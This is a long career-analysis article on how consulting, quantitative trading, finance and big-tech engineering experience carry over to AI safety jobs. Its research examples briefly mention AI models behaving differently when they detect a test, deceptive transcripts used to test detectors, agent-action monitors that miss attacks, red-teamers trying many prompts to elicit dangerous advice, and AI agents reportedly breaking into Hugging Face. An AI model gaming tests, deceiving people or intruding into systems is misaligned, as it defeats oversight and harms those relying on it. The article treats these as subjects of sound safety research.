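Consultants get a lot of practice at working out what an organisation should do, which is a large part of most senior operations jobs in AI safety, but much less at running what they recommend for years. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a COO's work often resembles what strategy consultants do in other industries, which is to find out how things work and improve the processes, though the COO stays to lead the implementation.

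That comparison comes from one unnamed person, and nobody appears to have measured how well former consultants do each part of the job. The ratings below are therefore a judgement based on the duties 80,000 Hours describes and on how consultants spend their time.

| Duty | Who usually does it | Practice in consulting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break down a vague question and recommend an answer | COO, chief of staff | Direct |
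| Write a work plan with dates and names | All four roles | Direct |
| Interview people to find out what is going wrong | COO, programme manager | Direct |
| Write a two-page briefing for a decision | Chief of staff | Direct |
| Manage people | COO, programme manager | Partial |
| Choose whom to hire | Recruiting lead, COO | Partial |
| Get staff to adopt a new process | COO | Partial |
| Stand in for the director | Chief of staff | Little |
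| Know who in the field might suit a job | Recruiting lead | Little |
| Keep a system working for years | COO | Little |
| Run payroll, tax and compliance | The COO's staff or contractors | Hardly any |

The ratings are for someone who has spent a few years at a firm and led a project or two. An analyst who leaves after 18 months probably hasn't managed anyone, while a partner may have hired dozens of people.

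### Chief operating officer

A COO decides on strategy with the other leaders, then sets up the management structure and processes for work such as hiring, pay and events. Suppose the director of a London nonprofit wonders whether to open an office in Washington. A former consultant would know to start by splitting the question into what an office could do that regular visits can't, what it would cost and who could run it. They'd then give each part to someone with a deadline, interview a dozen people and write up a recommendation. Fortune (2025) calls this kind of problem structuring the "superpower" that Citigroup's Jane Fraser learned as a young consultant at McKinsey.

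AI safety organisations often want reasoning presented differently, though. According to 80,000 Hours, they may ask applicants to argue in probabilities and show how they reached a conclusion. A consultant's slide might read "Open a Washington office in the first quarter". A COO might instead write that the office has a 60% chance of being worth its cost, that this estimate rests mostly on two conversations with congressional staff, and that the plan should be dropped if the preferred office head says no. One reason is that these organisations often take on problems few people have worked on, where feedback is scarce, so they can't rely on copying what worked elsewhere or on quickly correcting a bad plan.

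The COO also builds systems that must keep working as the organisation grows. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a staff handbook that can handle ten questions or a thousand. A consultant could write a good handbook, but would be working for another client by the time an employee found that it didn't cover parental leave in Germany. The consultant would therefore miss the chance to fix it, and people learn a lot about designing systems by fixing their own.

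COOs seldom run payroll themselves, so inexperience with it matters less than it might seem. They still need to know enough to choose a competent contractor and notice mistakes.

Consultants' experience of managing people is harder to rate. A project manager at a consulting firm sets goals for a few analysts, checks their work and gives frequent feedback, which is useful practice. However, the analysts soon move to another project, and the firm decides their pay and deals with poor performers. At a nonprofit, the same manager may have to spend six months helping someone who is struggling, then dismiss them and explain the decision to a small team that liked them.

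### Chief of staff

What a chief of staff does depends mostly on the leader. Some work across everything the leader does, sitting in on most meetings, managing the inbox and picking up whatever needs doing. Others take over one part of the work, such as communications or managing a group of employees. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading a hiring round and drafting public statements had been valuable partly because the chief executive could spend that time on more urgent strategic questions.

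Much of this should be familiar to consultants, who are used to preparing decisions for busy executives and learning enough about a new subject in a week to ask sensible questions. They have less practice at predicting what one person would decide. A good chief of staff eventually runs projects with little supervision because they know how the leader thinks, which takes months of working together to learn. A consultant who has worked for the same partner for three years may have done something similar, but one who changed teams with every project probably hasn't.

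A chief of staff also needs context to know how the director thinks. If a journalist asks for a comment while the director is on a plane, the chief of staff has to judge how the answer will look to donors, officials and researchers at the labs, which takes more than skill at writing briefings.

### Programme managers and recruiting leads

A programme manager takes an event, workshop, publication or fellowship from the first idea to the end. They research the idea, propose a strategy, decide what would count as success and then run the programme. The early part is similar to a consulting project. Later work on a fellowship includes finding mentors, sorting out visas and dealing with fellows who stop turning up. Work plans help, but a consultant who dislikes chasing people and fixing small problems will not enjoy the job. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder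 to find than researchers, because fewer candidates were interested.

A consultant can also do most of a research manager's job, with enough technical knowledge to tell a delayed experiment from a failed one.

Of the four jobs, recruiting lead probably depends most on contacts and knowledge of the field that consultants lack when they arrive. Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Lead*, a job advertisement from a Berkeley research centre, describes someone who spots promising people before others do, guides them through career changes and connects them to jobs. That person has to know many people in the field and understand what its organisations need. Many consultants have interviewed applicants for their own firm, so they know how to ask everyone the same questions and score the answers. But a big firm has a steady supply of applicants and has already decided what it is looking for. A recruiting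 lead often has to help write the criteria, design the work test and notice when an impressive applicant would be wrong for the job.

Recruiting for several client organizations is closer to consulting. Impact Ops provides finance, recruitment and other operations services to nonprofits, and its *Senior Recruitment Specialist* job ad lists managing several "high-value client relationships across AI safety" among the main duties. A former consultant would still have to learn who is who in the field, but would already know how to keep several clients informed at once.

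### A worked example: hiring 44 people in a year

Growth is a good test of these skills because it involves all four jobs. Take the earlier case of a nonprofit that plans to grow from 40 staff to 80 in a year. If 10% of the current staff leave in that time, it needs 44 hires. Suppose each post draws 500 applications and someone spends five minutes reading each one:

44 × 500 × 5 minutes = 110,000 minutes, or about 1,830 hours

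That is roughly a year's work for one full-time employee, before anyone has been interviewed.

A consultant would begin with an issue tree, a diagram that splits a question into branches. The branches should overlap as little as possible and together cover every answer worth considering. For the question "How can we hire 44 people this year and still do our other work?", it might look like this:

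- Need fewer hires
  - Keep more of the current staff
  - Drop some posts or use contractors
- Spend less time on each hire
  - Read fewer applications
  - Read each application faster
  - Test and interview fewer people
- Get more people to do the hiring
  - Employ a recruiting lead
  - Pay an agency

The next step is to put a rough number on each branch, so that nobody spends weeks on a small one. Halving attrition to 5% would mean two fewer hires and save about 83 hours of reading. That won't solve this problem, though it may be worth doing anyway because losing good staff is expensive.

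Reading fewer applications looks better. Some of the 44 posts will be for the same job, perhaps research engineer or programme manager, and many people will apply for more than one post. The nonprofit could run, say, 15 shared rounds, each filling about three posts and drawing 700 applications. Someone could first spend one minute on each applicant's two most important answers and pass 40% of applicants on to the full five-minute read. This would cut the average time per application to three minutes (1 + 0.4 × 5).

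| Plan | Applications | Minutes each | Hours of reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate round for each post | 22,000 | 5 | 1,833 |
| 15 shared rounds | 10,500 | 5 | 875 |
| 15 shared rounds with a quick first read | 10,500 | 3 | 525 |

A good analyst would then look for ways this could go wrong. In the earlier invented example of a chief-of-staff search, only three of 500 applicants were suitable. At that rate, a shared round with 700 applications would have about four suitable people for three jobs, and losing one or two of them to a quick read would outweigh the time saved. Most of the 44 posts should be easier to fill, but for the few senior ones it makes more sense to approach people directly and read every application carefully.

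Work tests would take more money and time after the reading stage. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, by a former urban planning consultant named Jim, mentions seven work tests that took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total, or about $216 each. If the nonprofit paid the same and tested 20 people for each post, it would spend about $190,000. Running 15 shared rounds with 25 tests each would reduce that to about $81,000. Marking those 375 tests at 45 minutes each would take about another 280 hours, mostly from people who already have little time to spare.

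The order of hiring also matters. By the end of the year, 44 of the 80 staff will have been there for less than a year. At one manager for every seven people, the nonprofit will need about eleven managers, up from about six now. If the new managers arrive last, the existing ones will each manage twelve people over the summer.

A sensible recommendation would be to hire a recruiting lead and a few managers first, through referrals and direct approaches, and to fill most of the other posts in shared rounds. After the first round, someone should slowly reread 50 randomly chosen rejections to check whether the quick read missed good people. A competent consultant could probably produce all this in two or three weeks.

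### Carrying out the plan

For many consultants the project would end there, or soon after. For a COO it has barely started.

As 80,000 Hours points out, even the best systems only work if staff use them. The head of research may not want a shared hiring round, because the engineering team got the best candidates last time. The director may insist on meeting every finalist. With three finalists per post, that means 132 interviews a year, or more than two a week. The researchers who agreed to mark work tests may have a paper due. Consultants have usually had to persuade clients too, but with a senior executive's backing and a fixed leaving date. The COO has to persuade colleagues they will see every day for years and whose help they will need again in March.

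Someone then has to run the rounds, which means answering applicants' questions, moving interviews when people are ill, checking references and sending more than 10,000 rejections. If rereading the 50 applications turns up five good people, they also have to change the questions halfway through the year and decide whether to write back to anyone already turned down.

By autumn, the COO will also have to deal with the results. Perhaps two of the new managers aren't coping. The COO chose them, knows the hiring was rushed, and must decide whether to coach them, move them or let them go. Few consultants have been in this position, because they rarely stay long enough to see which of their recommendations were bad.

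*Who needs consultants in the age of AI?* (Armstrong, 2026) calls getting a company to carry out recommended changes "a contact sport". Some consultants specialise in this and spend a year or more inside one client, which should prepare them better than a series of short strategy projects. Annie Liao, who left BCG and later founded the AI company Solaris, describes moving from advising to building as the biggest shift of her early career: "When you're operating, you're accountable for outcomes, not just ideas". Solaris isn't an AI safety organisation, but a consultant joining one would face much the same change.

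### What employers ask for

Employers' requirements fit this division fairly well. 80,000 Hours lists experience helping to grow a start-up or nonprofit ahead of senior consulting roles, and job advertisements show a similar preference.

Even Consultants for Impact, a careers nonprofit for consultants, doesn't ask for a consulting background in its advertisement for an *Operations Director / VP of Operations*, which has a deadline in July 2026. It wants someone who "has built or significantly scaled operations at a nonprofit or startup". The job is the most senior operations role in a team of five and pays $125,000 to $150,000. The new director will set up finance, HR, grant operations, technology, compliance and risk management, then lead the nonprofit's move to independence from its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles legal and financial matters for a smaller one.

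Other operations posts are similar. Musyimi's 2026 list of vacancies includes a director of operations for ERA, which runs AI safety fellowships in Cambridge. The job pays £80,000 to £100,000 and covers operations, finance, compliance and visas as the staff grows to 15–20 or more. Someone who has only advised on growth would have a lot to learn, probably without a colleague in the office who could teach them.

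A larger organisation can divide the work more. Constellation has about 250 researchers and other experts working at its centre each day and supports a network of 600 (Constellation, *Director of Business Operations*, 2026). An organisation of that size has more reason to employ specialists in finance or compliance. A former consultant could then concentrate on deciding what to improve, which might make the first year easier.

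### Consultants who made the move

Joping Chai is People and Operations Manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive people. Chai joined from outside the field, after jobs at BCG X (BCG's technology unit), the online shopping company Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. A short biography that BlueDot Impact published for an event lists these jobs but not which was most useful. It may well have been the one at the Public Service Division, which sets personnel policy for Singapore's civil service. Apollo is therefore willing to hire a former consultant for this work, but consulting may not be why it hired Chai.

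Cameron, a research manager on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes moving from consulting into AI safety in 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*. Cameron spent about ten years at consulting firms in the finance industry, managing data products for investment banks and later managing other product managers. The move took from August 2023 to January 2025 and about 20 applications, partly because Cameron had a new baby and would consider only permanent jobs in London. Cameron first aimed for technical research, but found during a course project that they were "technically very rusty". They then looked for other roles and became a research manager at MATS, a research fellowship.

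Cameron said that their people management and project management skills had carried over, but that their limited technical experience had not been particularly relevant. They also thought the field had many people straight from university, which left gaps for those with professional experience. But Cameron had managed the same kind of product for years and had direct reports. A strategy consultant who changes project every two months would have had less practice at both kinds of management.

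Jim, whose work tests came up earlier, had been a managing principal at an urban planning consultancy for 20 years. His earlier jobs included running a nonprofit. He decided to change careers at 57. Between January 2024 and April 2025 he sent 51 applications, and he counted 50 rejections. In June 2025 he became operations director at MATS.

Jim's account is the best evidence here for the difference between skill and context. He writes that he already had the core skills he offered MATS before he began his search, and that they had not grown much since. But he had come to understand the research, the organisations and the kinds of job they offered, and had got to know many of the people. He had also drawn up the first operations budget for the Centre for Effective Altruism and spent six months as a volunteer, part-time COO for Cadenza Labs, a small research group. His experience fits the scoring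 example based on Lazear's model, in which a consultant gained far more from learning about the field than from getting even better at analysis.

Jim's case is a poor guide to what someone leaving McKinsey at 26 can expect, because he had led organisations for decades. He also had savings and a supportive family, and could afford to work part-time while he looked. Even so, in November 2024 he was very unsure whether the change was viable. Finding a job was taking longer than he had hoped, so he joined a programme for people starting their own organisations while he kept applying for jobs.

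Others with some consulting experience went into different work. *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background* describes a career that included ten years as a school principal and two as a freelance social impact consultant. That career led to a job advising on AI law and policy at Successif, which helps professionals move into AI safety.

These four cases are all successes. Organisations that want more applicants published two of them, and people who had already found jobs wrote the other two about themselves. Some consultants must have taken an operations job in AI safety and left because it went badly, but none appears to have published an account of it. The closest evidence is about how hard the field is to enter. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, some of it in consulting, called entering the field the most complicated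 career change they had made.

### The record of Consultants for Impact

A larger sample would help, and Consultants for Impact is the obvious place to look for one. A few consultants from BCG and McKinsey started it in 2019 (Consultants for Impact, *Job vacancies at CFI*). They called it the Effective Altruism Consulting Network, after the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and at first they mainly introduced colleagues to the movement's ideas. It gained its first full-time employee in 2022. Sarah Pomeranz, a former strategy consultant at Accenture, has led it since that year (Consulting Magazine, *Sarah Pomeranz*). It now mainly helps consultants change jobs and helps employers find them.

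Consultants for Impact gets its funding largely from people worried about AI and other global catastrophic risks. According to the EA Forum, it received more than $150,000 in grants before 2022. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later gave much more. *Consultants for Impact General Support* announced $1,397,395 over two years, and *Consultants for Impact Career Transition Fellowship* announced $318,000 to try out a fellowship for people changing careers.

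When it adopted its current name in 2024, Consultants for Impact said it had advised more than 500 consultants one to one, made over 1,500 introductions and helped with more than 70 hiring rounds. It also said it had "meaningfully supported" over 30 moves into high-impact careers, which is about one move for every 17 people advised, or six moves a year. The eventual share could be much higher, because many of the 500 had probably spoken to an adviser only recently or had no plans to leave consulting yet.

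These counts are the organisation's own and cover every cause. Consultants for Impact says that consultants it has worked with have gone to Anthropic and the RAND Corporation, but also to the World Bank, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the animal welfare group Mercy for Animals. Nothing published shows how many of the 30 went into AI safety or what jobs they took. One of the four former consultants it named as successful senior people in effective altruism, Zach Robinson, runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which isn't mainly an AI safety organisation.

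More recent figures are larger but harder to interpret. A November 2025 press release, Hexa PR Wire's *Sarah Pomeranz Joins The Michael Peres Podcast To Build Purpose-Driven Careers*, says the network has guided more than 800 professionals. A 2026 job listing on the *Opportunities Board*, with an AI-written summary, refers to programmes for more than 2,500 consultants. A newsletter reader, for example, might count towards only one of these figures. Neither source updates the count of career changes.

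Consultants for Impact also argues that consultants are a good group to recruit from, because top firms often have over 100 applicants per place and test them hard, and many of those who get in want to leave after a year or two. Selective hiring doesn't show that the job trains people well, though. Someone who leaves after two years is also too junior for most of the posts that AI safety organisations say they can't fill. They could be a good programme manager or a junior member of an operations team, and might be ready for a senior post a few years later.

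Its results are hard to compare with those of similar groups. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people from any industry, estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025, but several groups can help the same person. For example, Jim attended a Consultants for Impact retreat, took High Impact Professionals' course and got advice from both Successif and 80,000 Hours, so all four could reasonably count his job at MATS as a success.

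## What does quantitative trading or other finance work prepare people for?

Quants spend much of their time checking whether a promising result is real or lucky, and so do researchers who run experiments on AI models. That makes trading good preparation for this kind of research. It is weaker preparation for leading an organisation, where it can take years to learn whether a decision was right. Bankers, private equity investors and accountants do different work, and their skills fit finance operations and grantmaking better.

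### From an idea to a trade

A quant looks for an edge, which is a reason to expect a bet to win more often than its price implies. Jane Street's In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research there, describes roughly four stages of the work in *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads. A researcher explores an idea, collects data, builds a model and then puts it into production.

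In Cho's example, a pension fund wants to make a large trade, and Jane Street has to offer a price without knowing how far the trade will move the market. A researcher might look through the fund's public filings and guess that most of its trades barely affect prices, but that one odd holding moves the market whenever the fund trades it. To test this, the researcher needs the dates, times and sizes of past trades and what prices did around them. Cho likes to start with a small data set and check it by hand, because problems are hard to spot in a table of a million rows. For example, if a company split each share into two, its share price would halve overnight, and a program that didn't account for the split would record a 50% loss.

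With only a few data points, Cho would choose a simple model because a complicated one would fit the noise. Even when a model predicts well, the work is "only halfway done", because the firm still has to work out how to trade on the predictions and build software that does so reliably.

Someone also has to decide how much to bet. A standard rule, the Kelly criterion, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that wins with probability *p*, the share of the money to stake is

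stake = 2*p* − 1

A 55% chance of winning therefore justifies staking 10%, which makes the money grow by about 0.5% per bet in the long run. At a stake of 30%, it shrinks by about 1.6% per bet, even though each bet is more likely to win than lose. Careful traders stake less than the formula gives because they never know *p* exactly.

Once the strategy is running, the quant compares its results with the predictions. Markets change often, so an edge that lasted two years can disappear, and the quant has to decide whether a bad week was chance or a sign that the edge is gone.

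### The same steps in AI safety

Each step has a counterpart in AI safety, though some are closer than others.

| Step | Quant | Safety researcher | Forecaster | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose an edge | Explain why a price is wrong | Explain why a model might behave differently in tests | Explain why a common estimate is too high | Argue that the field lacks something |
| Test it | Run the rule on past prices | Run repeated experiments on several models | Count how often similar things have happened | Try a small pilot |
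| Size the bet | Share of the firm's money | Computing power and months of work | A probability | Staff and budget |
| Watch the result | Profit or loss, often daily | Whether the result holds on new data and models | A score once the answer is known | What has changed a few years later |

Quantitative trading best prepares people for the research side of AI safety. A former quant investigating whether a model takes fewer shortcuts when it detects a test would know to read a few dozen transcripts before analysing thousands, and might find that the scoring program had counted every crashed run as good behaviour. They would also be used to weak effects and to dropping an idea after a month of work.

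Quants also learn that a model can score better without becoming more useful. On a recruiting page for the trading firm Optiver, a researcher explains that improving a model's metric may not improve the trading strategy, and that the researcher then has to work with traders and engineers to find out why. Similarly, a program that flags dangerous actions by an AI agent could raise its accuracy from 90% to 95% by getting better at easy cases and still miss every serious attack.

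A quant usually knows what to predict and soon learns from market data whether the prediction was right. A safety researcher may have to decide what counts as deception before measuring it, and may have no record to check whether examples were labeled correctly. Choosing the question takes research taste, the ability to pick promising research questions and drop poor ones without close guidance. A trader who has developed this taste in markets may still have very little of it in AI.

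Forecasters and traders both have to turn a vague belief into a number and change it when new evidence arrives. However, a trader who says 55% may have thousands of similar trades to learn from. Someone who estimates the chance of a catastrophic AI accident by 2030 has hardly any similar events, so it's hard to tell from a trader's record of accuracy how much their habits would help.

### Picking the best of many

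Before risking money on a trading rule, investors run a backtest to check how the rule would have done in the past. Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater before co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a made-up example in The New York Times' *What Does It Mean to Give Well?* (2025). If oil gets more expensive, railways' costs rise, so perhaps train stocks fall. When the backtest gives poor results, an investor might be tempted to adjust the rule until it works, for example by counting only large rises in the oil price, waiting a day before selling, or leaving out one railway. Each change sounds reasonable, but testing more versions makes it more likely that one will fit the past data by luck.

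The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Imagine a rule that is right half the time, tested on 400 cases. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

A single useless rule will usually score between 45% and 55%. If someone tries many useless rules and keeps the best, its score will look much better than that.

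| Useless rules tried | Expected score of the best | Chance that at least one scores 55% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 3% |
| 20 | 54.7% | 40% |
| 100 | 56.3% | over 90% |

The 400 cases could be trades, or they could be transcripts of an AI system at work, half of them honest and half deceptive, which a safety team uses to test a deception detector. If the team tries 20 versions of the detector's instructions and reports that the best one is right 54.7% of the time, that version would probably score about 50% on 400 new transcripts.

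A trader who believed such a result and followed the Kelly formula would stake 9.4% of their remaining money on each even-money bet, expecting to win 54.7% of the time. If the rule is really a coin flip, 200 wins and 200 losses at that stake would lose about 83% of the money, before trading costs.

The safest remedy is to set some data aside and test only the winner on it, once. If that isn't possible, the researcher can count every version tried and require a higher score. To keep the chance of being fooled at about 5%, the best of 20 rules would need to score about 57%, and the best of 100 about 58%. These figures assume the rules' scores are independent. Twenty versions with nearly the same wording would mostly make the same mistakes, so the best of them would gain less from luck.

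The bias also remains when the detectors have real ability. If all 20 were truly right 60% of the time, the best score among them would still average about 64.6%. A team that published that number would have a useful detector but would overstate its accuracy.

Taking the best of many attempts can be right when a safety team is testing what an attacker could do. If an attacker can try 100 prompts to make a model give dangerous advice, the team should try many too, and one prompt that works is enough to worry about. The team still has to rerun that prompt to see how reliably it works.

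A quant has probably learned all this by losing money on a strategy that did well in backtests. The detector team may never get that lesson, because nobody may notice if its detector misses deceptive transcripts after release. The former quant therefore has to stay strict without trading losses to reveal mistakes.

### How many bets does it take to learn?

Traders can learn quickly because they bet often. Suppose someone is right 55% of the time and wants to show that this isn't luck. The gap of 5 points has to be at least two standard errors, which requires

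*n* = (2 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 400 independent bets

| True hit rate | Bets needed | At 100 bets a day | At 5 bets a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 400 | 4 days | 80 years |
| 60% | 100 | 1 day | 20 years |
| 70% | 25 | Part of a morning | 5 years |

Testing whether a 55% hit rate is better than chance takes about 400 bets. A trader who makes several hundred bets a day could collect these within hours. The leader of an AI safety organisation might make five strategic bets a year, such as opening an office or starting a research programme, and would need 80 years. Even with 400 bets, someone whose true hit rate is 55% has only about an even chance of passing the test. They would need about 800 for an 80% chance.

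The trader's advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because bets made on the same day often win or lose together. If the results of 400 trades have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, they contain about as much information as 19 independent trades. Some funds hold positions for months or years, so their staff learn much more slowly than high-frequency traders.

The leader also gets some useful feedback in less than 80 years, because a new office produces more evidence than a single win or loss. Within three months, the director may know that nobody good will move to Washington, or that officials keep asking for more meetings. Someone who is right 70% of the time could also show it within about five years. But a leader can't detect small differences in judgement, and an ex-trader who was well calibrated about share prices could be overconfident about strategy for a long time without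 finding out.

Research is somewhere in between. Ryan Kidd of MATS estimates in *Give me feedback! :)* that a PhD student might see the results of about three research proposals, and a professor about 50. Fifty results are enough to distinguish a 64% hit rate from a coin flip at two standard errors, but three are almost no evidence either way. Kidd suggests giving beginners extra practice on past research decisions, where they can compare their choices with an expert's and see what happened. A trading firm might train juniors in a similar way, and a former quant would probably adapt to it easily.

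Feedback in AI safety work may be improving. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that the field used to be full of frustrating work with little feedback but now has many concrete projects with clear deliverables. An engineer can see within a week whether a monitoring tool runs, but it is still much harder to know whether the tool made a disaster less likely.

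### A trader who left in 2026

One quant trader with two years' experience took a sabbatical in the summer of 2026 to join MATS. For most of the programme, they expected to return to trading. They had known about AI risk for a while, but doubted that the theoretical arguments would prove correct and expected the world to respond sensibly if the danger grew.

The trader decided to stay in AI safety after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an account published that September, they also describe worrying about a similar shock in biology. A colleague at the trading firm had warned them that by the time the risks were clear, it might be too late to do anything about them, and this warning was one of the main reasons they acted.

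The trader thinks people from competitive industries have useful experience of running or building things and of working independently and under pressure. Savings also make it easier to try something that may fail. The trader recommends that people with a rare technical skill consider joining an existing organisation, and that those better at strategy, management or building things consider starting a new one.

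The trader also claims that trading firms draw mathematicians away from AI safety. By the trader's account, most students in this group at Cambridge hear about quant jobs in their first year. Internship applications open before they know about the safety programmes, and a summer at a trading firm seems like a small commitment. Those who do well are then offered a well-paid, respected job doing work they enjoyed, while students interested in safety often can't tell where to apply.

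This comes from one person's conversations, mainly with Cambridge students, but the firms do recruit hard. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reported in October 2026 that G-Research supports 43 PhD students at eight British universities and that Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. First-year pay for people with machine-learning PhDs was mostly between $450,000 and $650,000.

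How much AI safety loses as a result is less clear. The trader says MATS already gets more talented applicants than it can take. If every place would be filled anyway, a mathematician who chooses Jane Street deprives the field only of the difference between what they and the next applicant would have contributed. That could be large for someone exceptional, but for most people it would be small until the field has room for more people.

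The trader also says they know of extremely able people who moved into safety and nobody who went the other way. That is weak evidence, since someone at MATS will meet mostly people who moved in. Hedgeweek reports that former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, and Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI* describes another such move, by Anthony Forte. (None of these people is described as having worked on safety, so they don't contradict the trader directly.)

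### Do traders make good founders?

The trader's most ambitious claim is that people from top trading firms are unusually well placed to start AI safety organisations. The trader argues that the field has money, talented applicants and problems to work on, but too few organisations to bring them together. The trader guesses that, of about 400 attempts a year to start one, 20 to 40 are at least somewhat successful.

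A junior trader has some of the skills a founder needs, such as making decisions with incomplete information, stopping a bad idea quickly and writing their own software. But two years on a trading desk usually involve little hiring, fundraising or management, and the trader themselves thinks the problem is that organisations can't absorb and manage more people. A head of trading who has built a team of 30 would be much better suited to help with that. Both would still need to know the field well enough to see which problem nobody else is solving.

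GiveWell is the best-known success founded by people who worked at a hedge fund. Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky were at Bridgewater in 2006 when they and a few others tried to decide where to donate a few thousand dollars. Hassenfeld phoned charities that provide water in Africa and was told that $20 would give a child water for life. The charities couldn't explain how that worked or how they knew, and one replied, "We don't get questions like these from our million-dollar donors." The ratings he could find covered overhead spending, which didn't show whether a well was still working a year later.

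Hassenfeld and Karnofsky left Bridgewater in 2007 to work on GiveWell full time. Hassenfeld thinks GiveWell took its approach from investing, where being wrong costs money and people have to be careful not to fool themselves.

Karnofsky gives finance less credit. In 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013), he says he took his second hedge fund job because he thought it would make him better at understanding the world and making predictions. The fund's part of the market needed a lot of qualitative judgement, so this wasn't typical quant work. He says the idea for GiveWell came from being a donor who couldn't find the information he needed, and that GiveWell would have fallen apart without his passion for it. He also thinks he already had an entrepreneur's personality and might have started something earlier if he had realised, so his case seems to reflect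 selection more than training.

Karnofsky later co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, and now works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. His career shows that a hedge fund job needn't prevent someone from reaching a senior post in AI safety. But he had spent far longer in philanthropy than in finance before he took up that work, so it is hard to say how much the hedge fund job helped.

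GiveWell is also an example people remember because it succeeded, like the best of 100 trading rules, and nobody has a list of the organisations that former traders started and closed. On the trader's figures, between 5% and 10% of all attempts succeed. If the usual rate is 7.5% and former quants succeed twice as often, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 50 organisations founded by quants. The claim is plausible for some individuals, but it can't be tested for traders as a group until someone collects those cases.

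### AI labs are recruiting quants, but for what?

Frontier labs want people from trading firms. In June 2025, Anthropic held an event in Manhattan for about 150 quant researchers and planned a second in London, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity were also recruiting them. Mike Doonan, a technology recruiter, estimated that AI and software companies' requests for people with a quantitative finance background had risen 40–50% over the previous 12 to 18 months.

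Much of this hiring is for making AI products faster and more capable. Quants know how to cut delays in software, which helps a chatbot answer sooner. Some labs also sell products to financial companies. Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, suspected that many recruits who hoped to build world-changing AI would end up working out how to sell things through ads.

Anthropic groups safety and capabilities together when it says that quants' analytical thinking and research methods overlap with the challenges of "developing safer and more capable AI systems". The same experimental skills probably help with both, but a person who wants to reduce risk needs to know which one the job is for.

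None of the reported moves from trading firms to AI companies can be counted as a move into safety work. Aron Thomas and Charles Guo left Jane Street for Anthropic in 2025. Guo explained that AI was going to change a lot of things and that it seemed important to be involved, which could be a reason to do safety work or other AI work. Hedgeweek's October report says that several people had gone from Hudson River Trading to OpenAI and others from Two Sigma to Anthropic, but it doesn't mention their teams.

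Shashwat Goel was a quantitative research intern at Millennium, a hedge fund, in 2023. According to his website, by December of that year he had completed MATS and contributed to Center for AI Safety projects, including WMDP, which tests models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons. He had used machine learning at Millennium, but such a short internship probably explains little of what he did next.

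Pay is less of an obstacle for traders moving to an AI lab than to a nonprofit. In 2025, junior quants could earn a base salary of up to $300,000. Advisor Perspectives reports that AI companies could offer similar salaries, with shares in place of large bonuses. An AI safety nonprofit would rarely match that pay, so a trader who wants to keep their income may apply mainly to labs, where many openings are in capabilities work.

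### Banking, private equity and accounting

Most people in finance aren't quants, and the labs don't show the same interest in them as in people from trading firms. McMurray (2026), in *Anthropic hired Goldman Sachs' ex-chief security architect from Google*, describes technical hires from banks as much rarer. David LaBianca, the exception in the headline, is a security specialist who spent 12 years at Goldman Sachs and then six at Google before he joined Anthropic to work on security engineering.

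Nobody seems to have published a case of an accountant or private equity investor moving into AI safety, so we have to infer from the tasks how they would likely be useful.

Accountants are the easiest to place. Suppose a nonprofit has $6 million in the bank and spends $400,000 a month, so its money will last 15 months. If it plans to double its monthly spending over the next year in equal monthly steps, the money will run out in the eleventh month. If donors gave $2 million of the $6 million for one project, the rest of the organisation may run out much sooner. A good financial controller would notice these problems before the director signed a lease, and would also keep the accounts in order for auditors.

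Investment bankers can build the same forecast, though they have usually had less practice closing the books every month. Their experience presenting companies to investors could help with a large funding application, but they would have to get used to telling funders about weaknesses that a sales document might leave out.

Private equity work looks more like grantmaking. Before buying a company, an investor reads its accounts, questions its managers, calls its customers and asks what could go wrong. A grantmaker does similar checks on a nonprofit that wants $2 million. Hassenfeld's calls to water charities were an early example of such checks, and Karnofsky went from evaluating charities to running one of the largest funders of AI safety. But there are very few grantmaking jobs in AI safety.

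Private equity and grantmaking differ most after the money has been paid out. A private equity firm usually controls the company it buys, can replace the chief executive, and finds out how good its decision was when it sells. A grantmaker can ask for reports and refuse to renew the grant, but may never learn whether the $2 million did any good if the nonprofit was studying a risk that never materialised.

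## What does big-tech engineering experience add to safety engineering?

Infrastructure engineers at large technology companies spend years learning to change software without breaking it for the millions of people using it. Frontier labs need people who can do the same with safety software, and at least one lab is willing to teach them machine learning on the job. The experience is less useful in a six-person research group, where much of the code lasts about a week.

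### Research and implementation

The best evidence on how labs divide this work comes from MATS Research, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to pick the organisations, which included labs, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so a finding about frontier labs could come from two people or ten.

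Teichman found that safety research and production implementation are separate jobs at frontier labs. Researchers explore new ideas for making models safer. Implementation engineers turn the promising ones into production systems, where they have to improve one thing without damaging others. For example, a change that stops a model from explaining how to make a poison might also stop it from helping a pharmacist, or make it worse at coding. Teichman writes that nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab.

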